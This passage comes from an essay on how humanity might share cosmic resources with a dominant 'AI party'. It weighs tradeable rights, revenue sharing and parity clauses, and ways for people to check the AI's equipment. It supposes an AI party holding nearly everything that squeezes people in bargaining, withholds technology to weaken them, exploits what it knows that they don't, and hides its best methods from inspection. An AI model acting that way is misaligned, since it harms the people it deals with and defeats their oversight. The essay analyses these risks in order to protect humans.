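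If the AI party is the only buyer, it can offer just over 2.5 tonnes and refuse to offer more. People end up with 12.5 tonnes, worth the same 100 points as before, and the AI party keeps nearly all the gain. Both outcomes are efficient because people hold the early hydrogen and the AI party holds everything else, so the Coase theorem doesn't single out either one.

The AI party could also weaken people's position before bargaining. If it refused to supply fusion reactors, early hydrogen might be worth only one point a tonne to people instead of eight. Their slice would then be worth 30 points, and they might sell all of it for electricity worth 31.

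Selling jointly would help, because a single seller could hold out for a better price, while eight billion separate owners could undercut one another. If the two sides split the gain by settling halfway between 2.5 and 13.3 tonnes, people would have 143 points. Peterson and colleagues suggest as a model Poland's privatization, which gave 27 million people vouchers in competing investment funds. Competition between funds may improve management, but it would weaken people's position against a single buyer. Even a joint seller might gain little, because an AI party with 99 percent of everything could easily do without the rest.

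The best argument for tradeable rights is that people can refuse a bad swap, and nobody has to set a permanent exchange rate between iron and hydrogen. The four bad payments could happen only if people agreed to them, though they might agree to one by mistake because the AI party would know more about what it was buying and selling.

A share can be valuable to someone who can't use it if they can sell it. In a talk reported in Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights & Legal Considerations*, the space entrepreneur James Bennett described how an international conference gave every country a radio frequency slot, leaving small countries with a great deal of bandwidth to sell. He called this a terrible way to divide a commons, partly because it raises the question of who counts as equal. In the same seminar, the economist David Friedman pointed out that property needs monitoring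 and enforcement.

Humanity could share the income from resources instead of the resources themselves. Tideman proposes in *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities* that countries holding more than their share of natural wealth should compensate the others. Appraisers would estimate what each territory would rent for in its natural state. To get market evidence, they could auction short leases, perhaps for three years, on sample plots. Humanity could claim one percent of the rent on all cosmic resources in the same way, but an auction with one bidder provides very little evidence of value. To check that the price was fair, people would need to see what independent buyers paid for similar resources and know that those buyers weren't colluding.

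### Equipment as good as the AI party's

A parity clause would give people the same technology, heat sinks and storage as the AI party. Nobody seems to have proposed one for cosmic resources. It could change what humanity's share was worth, though it wouldn't set the share's size. People could use iron as fuel if they had access to a black hole, and owning fusion reactors could let them refuse a low offer for their hydrogen.

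Parity would help with some of the four bad payments more than others. Waste heat at 300 K is nearly worthless to anyone whose surroundings are at 288 K, but people with access to the same cold sky could get a lot of work out of it. Better collectors would make thin gas more useful, but a void would still contain very little. Good storage would let people keep resources for a trillion years, but it wouldn't help anyone who needed computation this century.

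The case for parity is strongest with knowledge, because the AI party could share a design or an algorithm and still have it. An equal slice works badly for knowledge, since one percent of an algorithm is useless, while a complete copy could multiply what people get from every watt they own. But by sharing knowledge, the AI party would lose its bargaining advantage, and it might reasonably worry about giving billions of people the means to build self-copying machines. Sharing heat sinks would also constrain the AI party, because radiators need open sky and it couldn't put warm structures of its own in the sky it leaves clear for people.

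To check parity, people would need to learn what the AI party itself used. They could measure the temperature of its radiators from a distance and compare how much work its machines did per watt with how much their own did. It would also help to have an exchange clause that let people choose any of the AI party's installations each year and swap one of their own for it, provided both had the same rated power. An AI party that kept the better machines would risk losing them, but it could still keep its best methods secret by not using them in any installation people might choose.
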